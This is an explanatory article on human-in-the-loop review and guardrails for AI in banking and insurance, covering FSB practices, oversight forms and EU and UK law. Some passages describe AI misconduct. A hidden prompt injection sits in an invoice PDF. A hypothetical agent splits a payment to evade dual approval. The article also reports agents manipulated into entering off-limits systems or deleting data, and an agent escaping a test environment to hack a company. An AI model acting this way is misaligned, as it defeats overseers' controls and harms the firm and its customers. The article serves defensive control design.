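# Human-in-the-loop and guardrails as controls on AI in finance

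## What problem do human review and guardrails solve in financial AI?

Human review and guardrails are two ways for banks, insurers and brokers to keep control of artificial intelligence (AI). In human review, a person checks what an AI system produces, or watches it at work, and can stop or correct it. A guardrail is a limit that the firm sets in advance on what the system may receive, produce or do, such as a maximum payment size. Banks already used similar controls when ledgers were on paper, capping what a cashier could pay out and requiring a second employee to sign for large sums. But firms now give AI systems work that several people used to handle, including judging who is a safe borrower, drafting loan documents and, increasingly, taking actions inside the firm's own systems.

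### The kinds of AI in use

Scoring models have the longest history. They turn facts about a customer or a transaction into a number, typically the chance that a borrower will default or that a card payment is fraudulent, and the firm acts on that number. Many now use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases instead of following an analyst's formula. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives an example in the June consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which it finalised in October. A regional bank uses models to watch small-business borrowers for weakening cash flow. In 2022 it identified more than 95% of its bad small-business loans at least three months before the borrowers had trouble with repayments, early enough to offer them a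 new schedule. The case study gives no figure for false positives, meaning healthy borrowers whom the models wrongly flagged.

A large language model (LLM) learns from vast amounts of text and generates new text in reply to a request, or prompt. It is a type of generative AI, a category that also includes tools for making images, sound and video. Another bank in the FSB's draft uses generative AI to pull figures out of loan applicants' financial documents and write a first version of the credit proposal. That used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. The tool extracts the figures with a little over 80% accuracy, so almost one in five could be wrong. It can still help a credit officer, but using its figures without checking them is dangerous.

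An AI agent carries out actions as well as producing text or scores. It receives a goal, plans the steps and uses other software to complete them. One large international bank has an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud around the clock and writes detection rules to intercept them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. According to the FSB, the agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules and has contributed to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses, though the case study does not separate the agent's share from that of the bank's other defences. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by Ruppert of FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States, lists agents that watch for market manipulation and agents that execute trades among the types that brokers are beginning to explore.

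### Controls, and the rule of two people

In financial risk management, a control is any measure that prevents, detects or corrects an unwanted event in a firm's operations. Preventive controls act before the harm, as when a payment system rejects any transfer above an employee's limit. Detective controls find events that preventive controls miss. For example, an accountant might compare the bank's own records with its account statements each evening and investigate any difference. Corrective controls repair the damage, such as by reversing a wrong entry or refunding a customer. Firms want all three because preventive controls sometimes fail and an undetected loss tends to grow.

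Supervisors look at AI in much the same way. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for examining banks' use of generative AI and agents. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, examiners may consider how a bank prevents unauthorised actions by an AI system, how it would detect and contain a failure, and whether it can suspend the system or reverse its actions.

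Under the maker-checker rule, a common preventive control in banking, whoever starts a transaction may not approve it. A clerk (the maker) enters a payment, a colleague (the checker) compares it with the paperwork and releases it, and the software prevents the same login from doing both. A dishonest clerk therefore needs an accomplice to commit fraud, and the checker can catch honest mistakes.

The rule depends on conditions that were easy to meet when the maker and checker were both clerks. The checker needs enough time for each case and must be able to see why the maker did what they did. It also helps if the maker handles similar cases consistently, so that an odd one stands out.

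### How AI strains these controls

Checking AI output at high volume takes a lot of staff time. An insurer in the FSB's draft gets about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary underwriting assessment, a first view of whether and on what terms it might insure someone. Each assessment used to take one to three working days. An AI system now drafts it in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews it. If each review takes ten minutes, 4,000 reviews take about 670 hours a month, the working time of about four people. Because drafting now takes almost no staff time and checking takes as much as before, a firm under pressure to show savings will try to save on checking.

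Speed is a separate difficulty, especially with agents. The FSB's draft describes real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions as impractical once a firm uses agents at scale. A single agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards its goal and can go wrong at any of them. If an agent takes 200 steps and each has an independent 99.9% chance of going right, about 18 in every 100 runs will contain at least one error. A reviewer who sees only the finished result may find the error after the agent has already acted on it.

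AI models can also be opaque. A machine-learning model for retail lending may combine hundreds of facts about an applicant in ways that its own developers cannot fully explain, and LLMs are even harder to explain. The FSB's draft describes an insurer that uses an LLM to help process claims, although the vendor admits that it does not fully understand how the model gets from input to output. The insurer has the model set out its reasoning step by step, but research has found that the steps an LLM sets out may differ from the ones it actually used. A checker who finds the explanation sensible therefore still may not know how the model reached its output. Ruppert raises a related worry about agents, whose long chains of steps can make an outcome difficult to trace afterwards.

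The last problem is that an LLM's outputs vary. Auditors can test an ordinary payment rule on a handful of cases, because the same input always gives the same result. An LLM may answer the same question differently at different times, and a small change in a prompt's wording can change the answer substantially. Often there is no single correct answer to check against. One firm in the FSB's draft therefore runs the same query several times, hours or days apart, to see whether the answers stay similar, and has a person review all of the output before staff circulate it. When an agent relies on an LLM to choose its next step, its actions can vary too. It might repeat a task, do things in the wrong order or stray outside its assigned work. The final FSB text still warns that highly autonomous systems may act unpredictably or outside their intended boundaries, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks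 Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

A fault in one widely used AI system can recur in every case the system handles until somebody notices. Clerks are also inconsistent and cannot always explain their decisions, but they work more slowly and make different mistakes from one another.

### One invoice, from inbox to settlement

A bank might use an AI agent to read its suppliers' invoices and propose payments. Suppose, for example, that the contractor that services the bank's cash machines sends an invoice for €48,200, but the purchase order, the bank's record of what it agreed to buy, shows €48,000. The table shows the steps from invoice to payment, with limits such a bank might choose.

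| Stage | What happens | Where a limit could act | Where a person could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The invoice arrives by email as a PDF | The mailbox accepts files only from registered suppliers | A clerk looks through the rejected emails |
| Reading | The agent extracts the supplier, amount, due date and bank account | A format check rejects impossible dates and account numbers | A clerk corrects any field the system marks as uncertain |
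| Matching | The agent compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of work done | Software blocks a repeated invoice number, or an amount more than 2% above the order | The manager who ordered the work sorts out a mismatch |
| Proposal | The agent drafts a payment instruction | The agent's login can draft payments but not send them, and the account must match the supplier file | A clerk can withdraw or amend the draft |
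| Approval | The draft waits in a queue | Above €25,000 the payment system requires two approvers | Each approver compares the draft with the invoice, then accepts or rejects it |
| Release | The payment system sends the instruction | A daily cap applies, and screening software holds payments to names on sanctions lists | An analyst examines held payments; a manager can halt the whole batch |
| Settlement | The money reaches the contractor's bank | Software flags any payment that has no matching invoice | An accountant investigates and, if necessary, asks for the money back |

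This invoice is €200 over the order, or about 0.4%, so it passes the matching test. Because it is above €25,000, two people must approve it. Some of these measures resemble those in the FSB's draft, which suggests human approval or dual authorisation for agents' transactions above a certain value, restrictions on agents' direct access to payment systems, and an audit trail of what each agent did.

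Before a payment is released, nearly all controls are preventive, and a mistake takes someone a few minutes to fix. After settlement, the bank can only detect and correct mistakes, and recovering the money depends on the other bank's cooperation and on the money still being there. This is a strong reason to put the most careful check just before release.

The agent has taken the maker's place under the maker-checker rule. The two approvers are still people, but the rule protects the bank only if they open the invoice itself. If the agent had misread the amount, its summary would repeat the error, and an approver who compared the draft with the summary would find no discrepancy.

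### Judgement and limits

Two variations on the story show how the two kinds of control differ. If a criminal gets into the contractor's email and sends the same invoice with a new bank account, the software blocks the payment because the account no longer matches the supplier file. It does this even late on a Friday or on the ten-thousandth invoice of the month, when a tired approver might well miss one altered line. In the second variation, the PDF contains a hidden instruction to pay at once (prompt injection). The agent might follow the instruction, but the payment would fail because the agent's login cannot send money.

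Suppose a burst pipe floods a branch, and the contractor repairs the cash machines overnight without waiting for a purchase order. The invoice is genuine and the bank owes the money, but the matching rule blocks the payment, which is a false positive. The branch manager, who saw the flood, can confirm in a minute that the invoice is genuine.

Human oversight covers every arrangement by which people approve, monitor, stop or correct an AI system. It lets a person judge a case using facts that nobody planned for. A guardrail quickly applies the same preset limit to every case, so it is only as good as the foresight of whoever set it. If the criminal had first tricked an employee into changing the account number in the supplier file, the account numbers would match and the payment would go through. An approver who found the change odd and called the contractor on a number the bank already held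 could still stop it.

Human review and guardrails often work as one mechanism. The €25,000 threshold, for example, is a limit that only brings in a second person. This is escalation, which means passing a case from the system to a person when it meets a set condition. The FSB gave escalation more weight in its final text. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. American regulators are also asking banks about both controls, according to the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Their questions cover the limits on AI systems, the safeguards against agents exceeding their authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how a bank would shut down an autonomous system.

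### Rules, guidance and voluntary frameworks

How far a firm must use these controls depends partly on the legal status of the document that describes them. Laws and regulations are binding, and a firm that breaks them risks a penalty. Supervisory guidance describes what a supervisor regards as sound practice, and the FDIC's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* states that in the United States it lacks the force of law. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not cover generative AI or agents, a bank will not be criticised merely for departing from the guidance, but supervisors may act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices. Breaching guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, Singapore's financial regulator, is not an offence, but Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* notes that it can affect how risky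 the authority considers the firm. The new framework from the OCC (2026) guides examiners and places no new requirements on banks. Voluntary frameworks give firms the most discretion. The FSB calls its sound practices a menu from which firms may choose what suits their size and risks, though they must still follow any relevant local law.

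## What forms can human oversight take?

People can oversee a bank's invoice agent in several ways. Someone could approve each payment before it goes out, or watch the payments and step in when one looks wrong. Senior managers could instead set limits on what the agent can do and review them every few months. People use "human in the loop" loosely for any of these arrangements, but they fail in different ways, and a bank that confuses them may believe it has a check that it lacks.

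### Where the terms come from

The "loop" in "human-in-the-loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off and then measures again. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. A pilot who holds an aircraft at a fixed height by reading the altimeter and moving the stick is in the loop because they do the comparing and adjusting. In a human-in-the-loop simulation, a real person flies a simulated aircraft, so the results include human reactions and mistakes. In both cases, the system could not run without the person. Writers on AI instead use the phrase for someone who supervises a machine that could run without them.

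Two documents from 2019 expanded the phrase "human in the loop" into a set of categories. In January, Singapore's data protection commission published its *Model AI Governance Framework*, a voluntary guide for companies that it revised a year later. With a human in the loop, the AI only makes recommendations, and a person must give the command to proceed. With a human over the loop, the AI runs while a person supervises it and can take control if something unexpected happens. With a human out of the loop, the AI acts alone and nobody can override it. Companies choose between the three based on how likely the AI is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. An online shop's product recommendations, for example, might reasonably run with a human out of the loop.

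In April, an expert group advising the European Commission issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which describe a slightly different set of forms of oversight. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision the system makes, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors it once it is running. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decides whether and when to use it.

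The two sets overlap, but they define "in the loop" differently. Singapore's definition requires a person to act before a decision takes effect, while the European group's only requires that a person be able to intervene. Neither the European group's set nor the list for financial firms in the FSB's June draft has a category for AI that runs without oversight. GFMA (2026), a global trade association for large financial firms, asked the FSB in July to avoid wording that might seem to require human oversight of every use of AI. It argued that automated alerts and independent testing may do more good for low-risk internal tools than a manual review that adds nothing. This is reasonable for software that tidies up the minutes of internal meetings, since a firm that can label such a tool "out of the loop" has less reason to add a token reviewer.

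### The FSB's six forms

The FSB's draft describes six common forms of human oversight, which the table summarises, but does not treat the list as complete. Human oversight remains one of 12 voluntary practices in the final version, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), how intensive oversight should be depends on the materiality of the use (how much harm it could do if it went wrong) and its risk, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is.

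| Form | Who acts | When | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | An approver | Before each decision takes effect | Release, change or refuse it | Review something the system never puts forward |
| AI-in-the-loop | A person who receives alerts from a second AI system | Before or after the decision, depending on the set-up | Investigate and respond | Respond to a problem the second system misses |
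| Human-on-the-loop | A monitor | While the system runs, at intervals or after an alert | Correct a case or take it over | Prevent a mistake that looks normal |
| Human-in-command | Senior managers | Before launch and at later reviews | Set, widen or withdraw the system's powers | Judge individual cases |
| Kill switch | Authorised staff | Once somebody notices trouble | Halt or restrict the system | Undo what it has already done |
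| Contestability | The person affected, then a reviewer | After the decision | Appeal, and obtain a correction or compensation | Find mistakes that nobody complains about |

A bank could use all six of these forms of oversight on one agent, because they are not steps on a scale from more oversight to less. If the agent handles money, the bank probably should use most of them.

### Approving each decision

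The FSB defines human-in-the-loop as a person approving every decision the AI makes. It suggests this approach when accuracy matters more than speed, such as in approving a health insurance claim. The invoice agent's payments already work this way. No money moves while a draft payment is in the queue waiting for approval.

Having humans approve every decision is hard to achieve because a single payment involves several decisions. Before the agent drafts the payment of €48,200 to the cash-machine contractor, it has decided which figure on the page is the total, which purchase order the invoice belongs to and which bank account to use. The approvers see these decisions only as entries in a finished draft, and to check them they have to repeat part of the agent's work.

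The approvers also see only the payments that the agent proposes. Suppose the agent mistakes the contractor's invoice for an advertisement and files it away. No draft payment reaches the queue, so even two careful approvers can't catch the mistake, and the bank finds out when the contractor complains or stops repairing the machines. To put a person in the loop for all the agent's decisions, the bank would have to show someone the invoices the agent set aside as well as those it proposes to pay. The same gap exists in lending if a bank's staff review only the applications that a model recommends for approval.

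### Watching the system at work

With a human on the loop, the AI acts on its own and a person steps in periodically or when needed. The FSB's example is a customer-service chatbot that answers routine questions by itself but alerts an employee if the customer seems frustrated or if there are more requests than it can handle.

To work like this, the invoice agent would need a login that can send money, perhaps only for bills under €500 from long-standing suppliers. A clerk would follow the payments on a screen, hold any that looked odd and correct any mistakes in the rest afterwards. If this clerk is at lunch, the payments still go out. The most useful way to tell the two forms apart is by what happens when nobody responds. This difference matters most when staff are ill or alerts arrive faster than anyone can read them.

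The clerk also needs some reason to look at a particular payment. One possible trigger is a low confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how likely it is to be right. This works if a smudged figure lowers the score, but not if the agent reads €170 as €470 with high confidence. The spending limit would not catch that mistake either, because both amounts are below €500, but the comparison with the purchase order should.

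A firm can move between forms of oversight as it gains experience. The FSB's draft suggests setting triggers for these changes in advance, based on the system's performance or on requests from users. A bank might approve every payment by an AI agent for the first six months, then let the agent pay small bills alone, but return to full approval if more than one payment in 200 is wrong. Setting this rule early helps because the bank may have moved the approvers to other work by the time errors rise.

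The FSB uses "AI-in-the-loop" for arrangements in which AI helps people with oversight. A second AI system might compare each of the agent's drafts with the original PDF and the contractor's earlier invoices. If the contractor usually charges about €9,000, the second system could flag the bill for €48,200 for an analyst to investigate. The FSB expects that firms may need this help as they use AI more widely, though how well AI can monitor AI at scale is a separate question.

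The analyst now depends on the second system for alerts. If both systems run on the same large language model, they may misread a smudged figure in the same way, and the analyst will receive no alert. The label also doesn't show whether the payment waits for the analyst, which a bank needs to know. The analyst is an approver if the payment waits, but a monitor if it goes ahead in the meantime, and a monitor may have to ask for the money back.

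### Setting the system's powers

People in command make the broadest decisions. According to the FSB, they choose how much autonomy the AI has, set its guardrails and manage its overall impact, and this form of oversight is meant for highly autonomous systems such as agents. At the bank, the head of payments and a risk committee might set the agent's limits before launch, such as the 2% margin over the purchase order, and revisit them later. They can also withdraw the agent, which an approver usually cannot do.

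The limits on the agent are therefore also human decisions, made months before the invoice arrives. JPMorganChase listed similar practices in its response to the FSB's draft, including defining each agent's identity and delegated authority, giving it the least access it needs, setting boundaries beyond which a higher-risk action must go to a person, and making named people accountable.

To use their authority well, people in command need evidence about what the agent might do. DIGIT reports a case study from the FSB's final text in which a large life insurer tested its own agents. The insurer found that the agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems that were off limits, and one agent tried to delete data files. A manager who knows this can make sure that the agent's login cannot delete anything, which is much more dependable than hoping a monitor will spot the attempt.

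However, managers in command do not see individual invoices. If a criminal's account number replaces the contractor's, the managers may learn of it a month later from a report on losses. They also rely on what their staff tell them, and a team that has promised savings from the agent may be slow to report that the agent needs tighter limits.

### Stopping the system

A kill switch lets a person halt an automated system or restrict what it does. The FSB's draft covers mechanisms ranging from a complete shutdown, which a trading firm might use on software that is placing orders by itself, to a gradual one, in which people take over the system's work in stages.

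The bank might begin a gradual retreat by taking away the invoice agent's ability to draft payments, so that the agent still reads invoices but clerks write the drafts. If the agent was misreading invoices too, the bank would suspend its login and staff would do everything by hand. Suspending the login does not stop drafts that approvers have already released to the payment system, so someone also has to halt the payment batch. The instructions for the switch therefore need to cover both systems.

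Someone has to notice a problem before using a kill switch, and stopping the agent does not recover money that has already left the bank. JPMorganChase's list includes circuit breakers as well as human override. A circuit breaker trips automatically when a measurement passes a set level, for example when the agent drafts five times its normal number of payments in an hour. No one has to be watching, but the breaker responds only to measurements that someone chose beforehand.

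The switch also has to work wherever the agent is operating. CNA mentions a July incident that worried policymakers, in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A bank that can shut down only its own server would have little control over an agent that had gained access to someone else's.

Stopping an agent can also disrupt the bank's work. If the agent has handled invoices for two years, the bank may no longer have enough clerks who know how to match them, and suppliers will go unpaid while it finds some. The FSB's final text lists this loss of skills as a risk of AI. Managers will hesitate to press the switch if they know that nobody can take over the work, so the bank has to keep some staff in practice for the switch to be usable.

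### Appealing against a decision

The sixth form, contestability, lets customers and others outside the firm who are affected by an AI system's output appeal to a person and seek a remedy. The FSB gives the example of a customer who appeals against a loan refusal because they suspect the AI was biased. An appeal is worth little unless the employee who hears it can change the result.

The contractor could use a similar route if the agent rejected its invoice for the emergency repair, which had no purchase order. It would call the bank and explain about the flood, and an employee would review the case. The contractor has information that the bank's systems lack, and a strong motive to get the error corrected.

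The same motive makes people less likely to appeal against errors that benefit them. A contractor that receives €48,200 twice has less reason to call, and a borrower whom a model wrongly accepts for an unaffordable loan is unlikely to appeal. Many people who lose out never learn that AI was involved, or lack the time to argue. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that a system works well.

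### One phrase, several controls

In finance, "human-in-the-loop" can mean different amounts of checking. FINRA, the US brokers' regulator, uses "human-in-the-loop review" for a practice that includes regularly checking a model's outputs for errors or bias. A firm could do this by checking a sample of outputs it has already used. Under the FSB's definition, that would be closer to human-on-the-loop, because nobody approves each output before it takes effect.

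Regular checks of a sample are a good way to find widespread faults but a poor way to stop a single wrong payment. Suppose the bank's agent handles 3,000 invoices a month and gets 1% of them, or 30, wrong. If a clerk checks a random sample of 50, there is only about a 40% chance that it contains any of the 30 errors, whereas approvers who look at every draft have a chance to catch them all. If a software update then causes the agent to misread a fifth of all invoices, the clerk's sample will contain about ten errors and the fault will be obvious. Regular checks can also reveal bias, which is often invisible in a single case.

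People can also disagree about which decision the human must review. In the fraud example from the FSB's draft, analysts approve each rule that the bank's agent writes, and GFMA calls this human-in-the-loop review. That description is accurate for the rules, but not for the decision to block a particular customer's payment, because an approved rule may block thousands of card payments without anyone approving each one.

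GFMA says inconsistent definitions already add cost and complexity for firms that work across borders. It asked the FSB to align its terms with widely available references, such as the AI Lexicon published in the United States in February 2026. The Lexicon comes from the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group of the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the government to protect the financial system. The US Treasury backs the Lexicon, but its use is optional, so a bank cannot assume that a software vendor or a foreign regulator uses the same definitions.

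Contracts and internal policies are safer when they describe the oversight arrangement instead of relying on the label "human-in-the-loop". The wording "An employee compares every payment draft with the invoice, and the payment system will not release the draft until the employee accepts it" leaves little room for misunderstanding. A vendor that promises only "human-in-the-loop oversight" might mean the same arrangement, or might mean that someone looks at a report once a week.

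### What makes oversight meaningful

A person can formally hold any of these roles without making a difference. The FSB's draft calls oversight meaningful, rather than nominal or box-ticking, if the people involved have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

People need information as well as skill to oversee an AI system. The bank's approvers need time and the original invoice, as any checker would, but they also need to know what kinds of mistake the agent tends to make. Some of this depends on whoever built the software, so the FSB suggests that firms buying an AI system ask how far its design allows people to oversee it, and whether anyone at the provider checks new versions before they go live.

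A capable approver may still lack authority. If a junior employee needs consent to refuse a payment from a manager who is keen to keep suppliers happy, the employee will soon learn to accept doubtful drafts. The bank could instead let any approver hold a payment for a day without giving a detailed reason. This would delay some genuine payments, but a delay usually costs much less than paying a criminal.

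Incentive is probably the condition firms are most likely to neglect. If a bank judges approvers by how quickly they clear the queue, careful checks count against them. The FSB wants firms to reward the quality of oversight decisions, partly to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It also suggests that the people who designed a system should not monitor it after launch, since they may be reluctant to find fault with their own work.

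The FSB recommends studying the pattern of approvals too. Reviewers who accept everything may be rubber-stamping, and if they constantly override an agent, it may not be doing what the firm wants. But the approval rate alone is hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers release 995 of every 1,000 draft payments. If the agent gets five in 1,000 wrong, the reviewers may be catching every mistake. If it gets 30 wrong, at least 25 wrong payments are going through. To tell these cases apart, the bank needs a separate estimate of the agent's error rate, for instance from a team that reworks a sample of invoices from scratch.

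GFMA agrees that firms and supervisors should judge oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step exists. Its members would save money if supervisors accepted fewer manual reviews, but the argument is sound. Some officials have been moving in a similar direction. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important to retain overall accountability. Accountability gives a senior manager a good reason to build checks that work, but if the manager answers for losses only after they occur, the bank still needs a person or system to stop a wrong payment before the money leaves.

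### Why agents are not "synthetic employees"

The FSB's June draft suggested that, as firms used more agents, they should adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The idea has some appeal because banks already know how to give a new clerk an identity, limited access and a supervisor, and how to remove that access when the clerk leaves. An agent needs the same things, and the draft separately recommended giving each agent its own identifier.

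GFMA objected to the phrase in its July response. It accepted that some controls on agents may resemble those on employees, but wanted firms to focus on being able to trace what an agent did, hold someone accountable for it and match the oversight to the risk. In October the FSB removed the advice. According to CNA, the FSB's final text instead says firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret the goals they receive in unexpected ways. The FSB attributed its changes on agents to feedback on its draft, financial firms' growing interest in the technology, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. GFMA's letter may have contributed.

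The invoice agent shows why the comparison could mislead. Suppose the bank tells the agent to get suppliers paid as fast as possible. The agent finds that drafts above €25,000 wait longer because they need two approvers, so it splits the contractor's bill into two drafts of €24,100. Most clerks would know without being told that splitting a payment to avoid a second signature is a serious breach, and they would fear losing their jobs. Human resources controls rely on both that understanding and that fear, but the bank cannot assume that either will restrain an agent. The bank has to program the payment system to total all drafts for the same invoice before applying the threshold.

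An agent can also change faster than an employee. The FSB warns in its final text that agents' actions and capabilities may shift, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to PYMNTS. A clerk who moves to a more powerful job normally goes through an interview and a fresh check of their access rights, but an invoice agent might gain the ability to email suppliers through a routine software update. It could then ask a supplier to confirm new bank details, which none of its overseers had planned for. An annual appraisal would come much too late, so the bank needs to review the agent's permissions and the form of oversight each time the agent's tools or instructions change.

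## When do financial rules require a person to be involved?

Few financial rules require a person to approve an AI system's decision before it takes effect. More often, a law entitles the customer to a review by a person afterwards, or requires the firm to use a system that a competent employee can understand and stop. Other texts that banks study closely impose no legal duty. In the European Union, an applicant refused a loan by a model can ask for a person to reconsider, while in the United States federal law entitles the applicant only to the reasons for the refusal.

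### High-risk AI under EU law

The EU's AI Act, a binding regulation, places many of its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Two of these uses are in finance: judging a person's creditworthiness, including credit scoring, and assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt from the credit category. Both categories cover only natural persons, so a model that scores limited companies falls outside them. Models that price car or home insurance are also excluded, because the insurance category covers only life and health. In an August 2025 opinion, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, asked for human oversight in proportion to the risk for insurance uses outside the high-risk category.

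According to William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm that a system that evaluates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk whatever else it does. A lender therefore cannot avoid the duties for high-risk systems by buying credit scoring as part of a larger package that also drafts letters and books appointments.

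The Act's requirements for human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, fall first on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider has some room to adapt them.

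The provider of a credit-scoring system might display the facts that lowered a score most and warn that the model is unreliable for people who have lived in the country for less than a year. It might also give the loan officer a field for recording a different decision and make sure that the bank's systems act on that decision.

None of this requires the bank to have an officer approve each loan. Article 14 sets a strict approval rule only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A lender could comply by having staff monitor the model (a "human on the loop"), provided they can change individual results.

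Article 14 also directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider that trained its model on poor data cannot comply with the Act just by telling lenders to check the results carefully.

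Under Article 26, the firm that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Banks already have many rules on how they make credit decisions, and the Act lets them combine some of its requirements with those rules. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for EU banks, compared the Act with banking and payments law during 2025, focusing on credit scoring. A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025) reports that the EBA found no provision in the Act for combining its human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity requirements with existing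 rules. Members of an existing credit committee may provide the oversight, but the bank still has to check that they can do everything Article 14 requires.

### A later start, and relief for older systems

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before then, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them. The new date for credit scoring and for life and health insurance is 2 December 2027. The technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule, and the legislators judged that keeping the old date would have raised costs without good reason.

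The amended Act also exempts many systems already in use before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already in use if the first unit of its type and model lawfully came into use before that date. For example, a vendor that supplies a scoring system to one lender in November 2027 can still sell it to others in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

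Two people refused by different banks on the same day in 2028 may therefore have been scored by systems subject to quite different legal requirements. The exemption also gives firms a reason to launch models before the deadline and to put off redesigning them afterwards, even if a redesign would improve them. Lenders often retrain their models on new data, and will have to decide whether retraining counts as a significant change in design.

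### The right to a human decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, already gives applicants in the EU some protection. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

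A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

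Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It does not apply if an employee makes the decision with a model's help, so a lender has a reason to put someone between the model and the customer. European data protection authorities addressed the most obvious abuse of this, token human involvement, in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

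A harder case arises when one company produces the score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scores how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as "OQ" after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

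If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation under the rules on automated decisions because it decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained a score that it had not calculated. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA (case C-634/21), holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, so firms must comply even if the customer never mentions it.

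After this ruling, a bank cannot assume that having an employee make the final decision satisfies the law. If the employee follows the score nearly every time, the score may still count as the decision, and the bureau then needs one of the three legal grounds for producing it. A bank that wants its employees' judgement to count should be able to show cases where it changed the outcome, such as applicants with poor scores who received loans after someone studied their bank statements. The Court did not say how often employees must depart from the score, so lenders have to guess how much independence is enough.

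The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, makes the argument over "solely" less important for most consumer loans. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The consumer can get a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The directive excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, and details differ between countries because they implement it through their own laws.

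### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. A firm no longer needs a contract, explicit consent or legal authority to let a machine make a significant decision, and can instead use almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for handling personal data. Much tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so the change helps a card issuer more than a life insurer.

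In return, the firm must have safeguards that give customers information about significant automated decisions it has made about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The Act also defines a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, a firm must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of characteristics such as a person's finances or reliability. Ministers can make regulations that specify what does or does not qualify as meaningful involvement. The person must be involved in taking the decision itself, so an analyst who designed the model last year or an auditor who will check a sample next month does not count as involved in a refusal made today.

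Suppose a bank asks one officer to confirm 400 refusals in a 400-minute working day. The officer has one minute for each, which is enough to read the model's summary but not to examine the applicant's income. The bank would be unwise to call this meaningful involvement.

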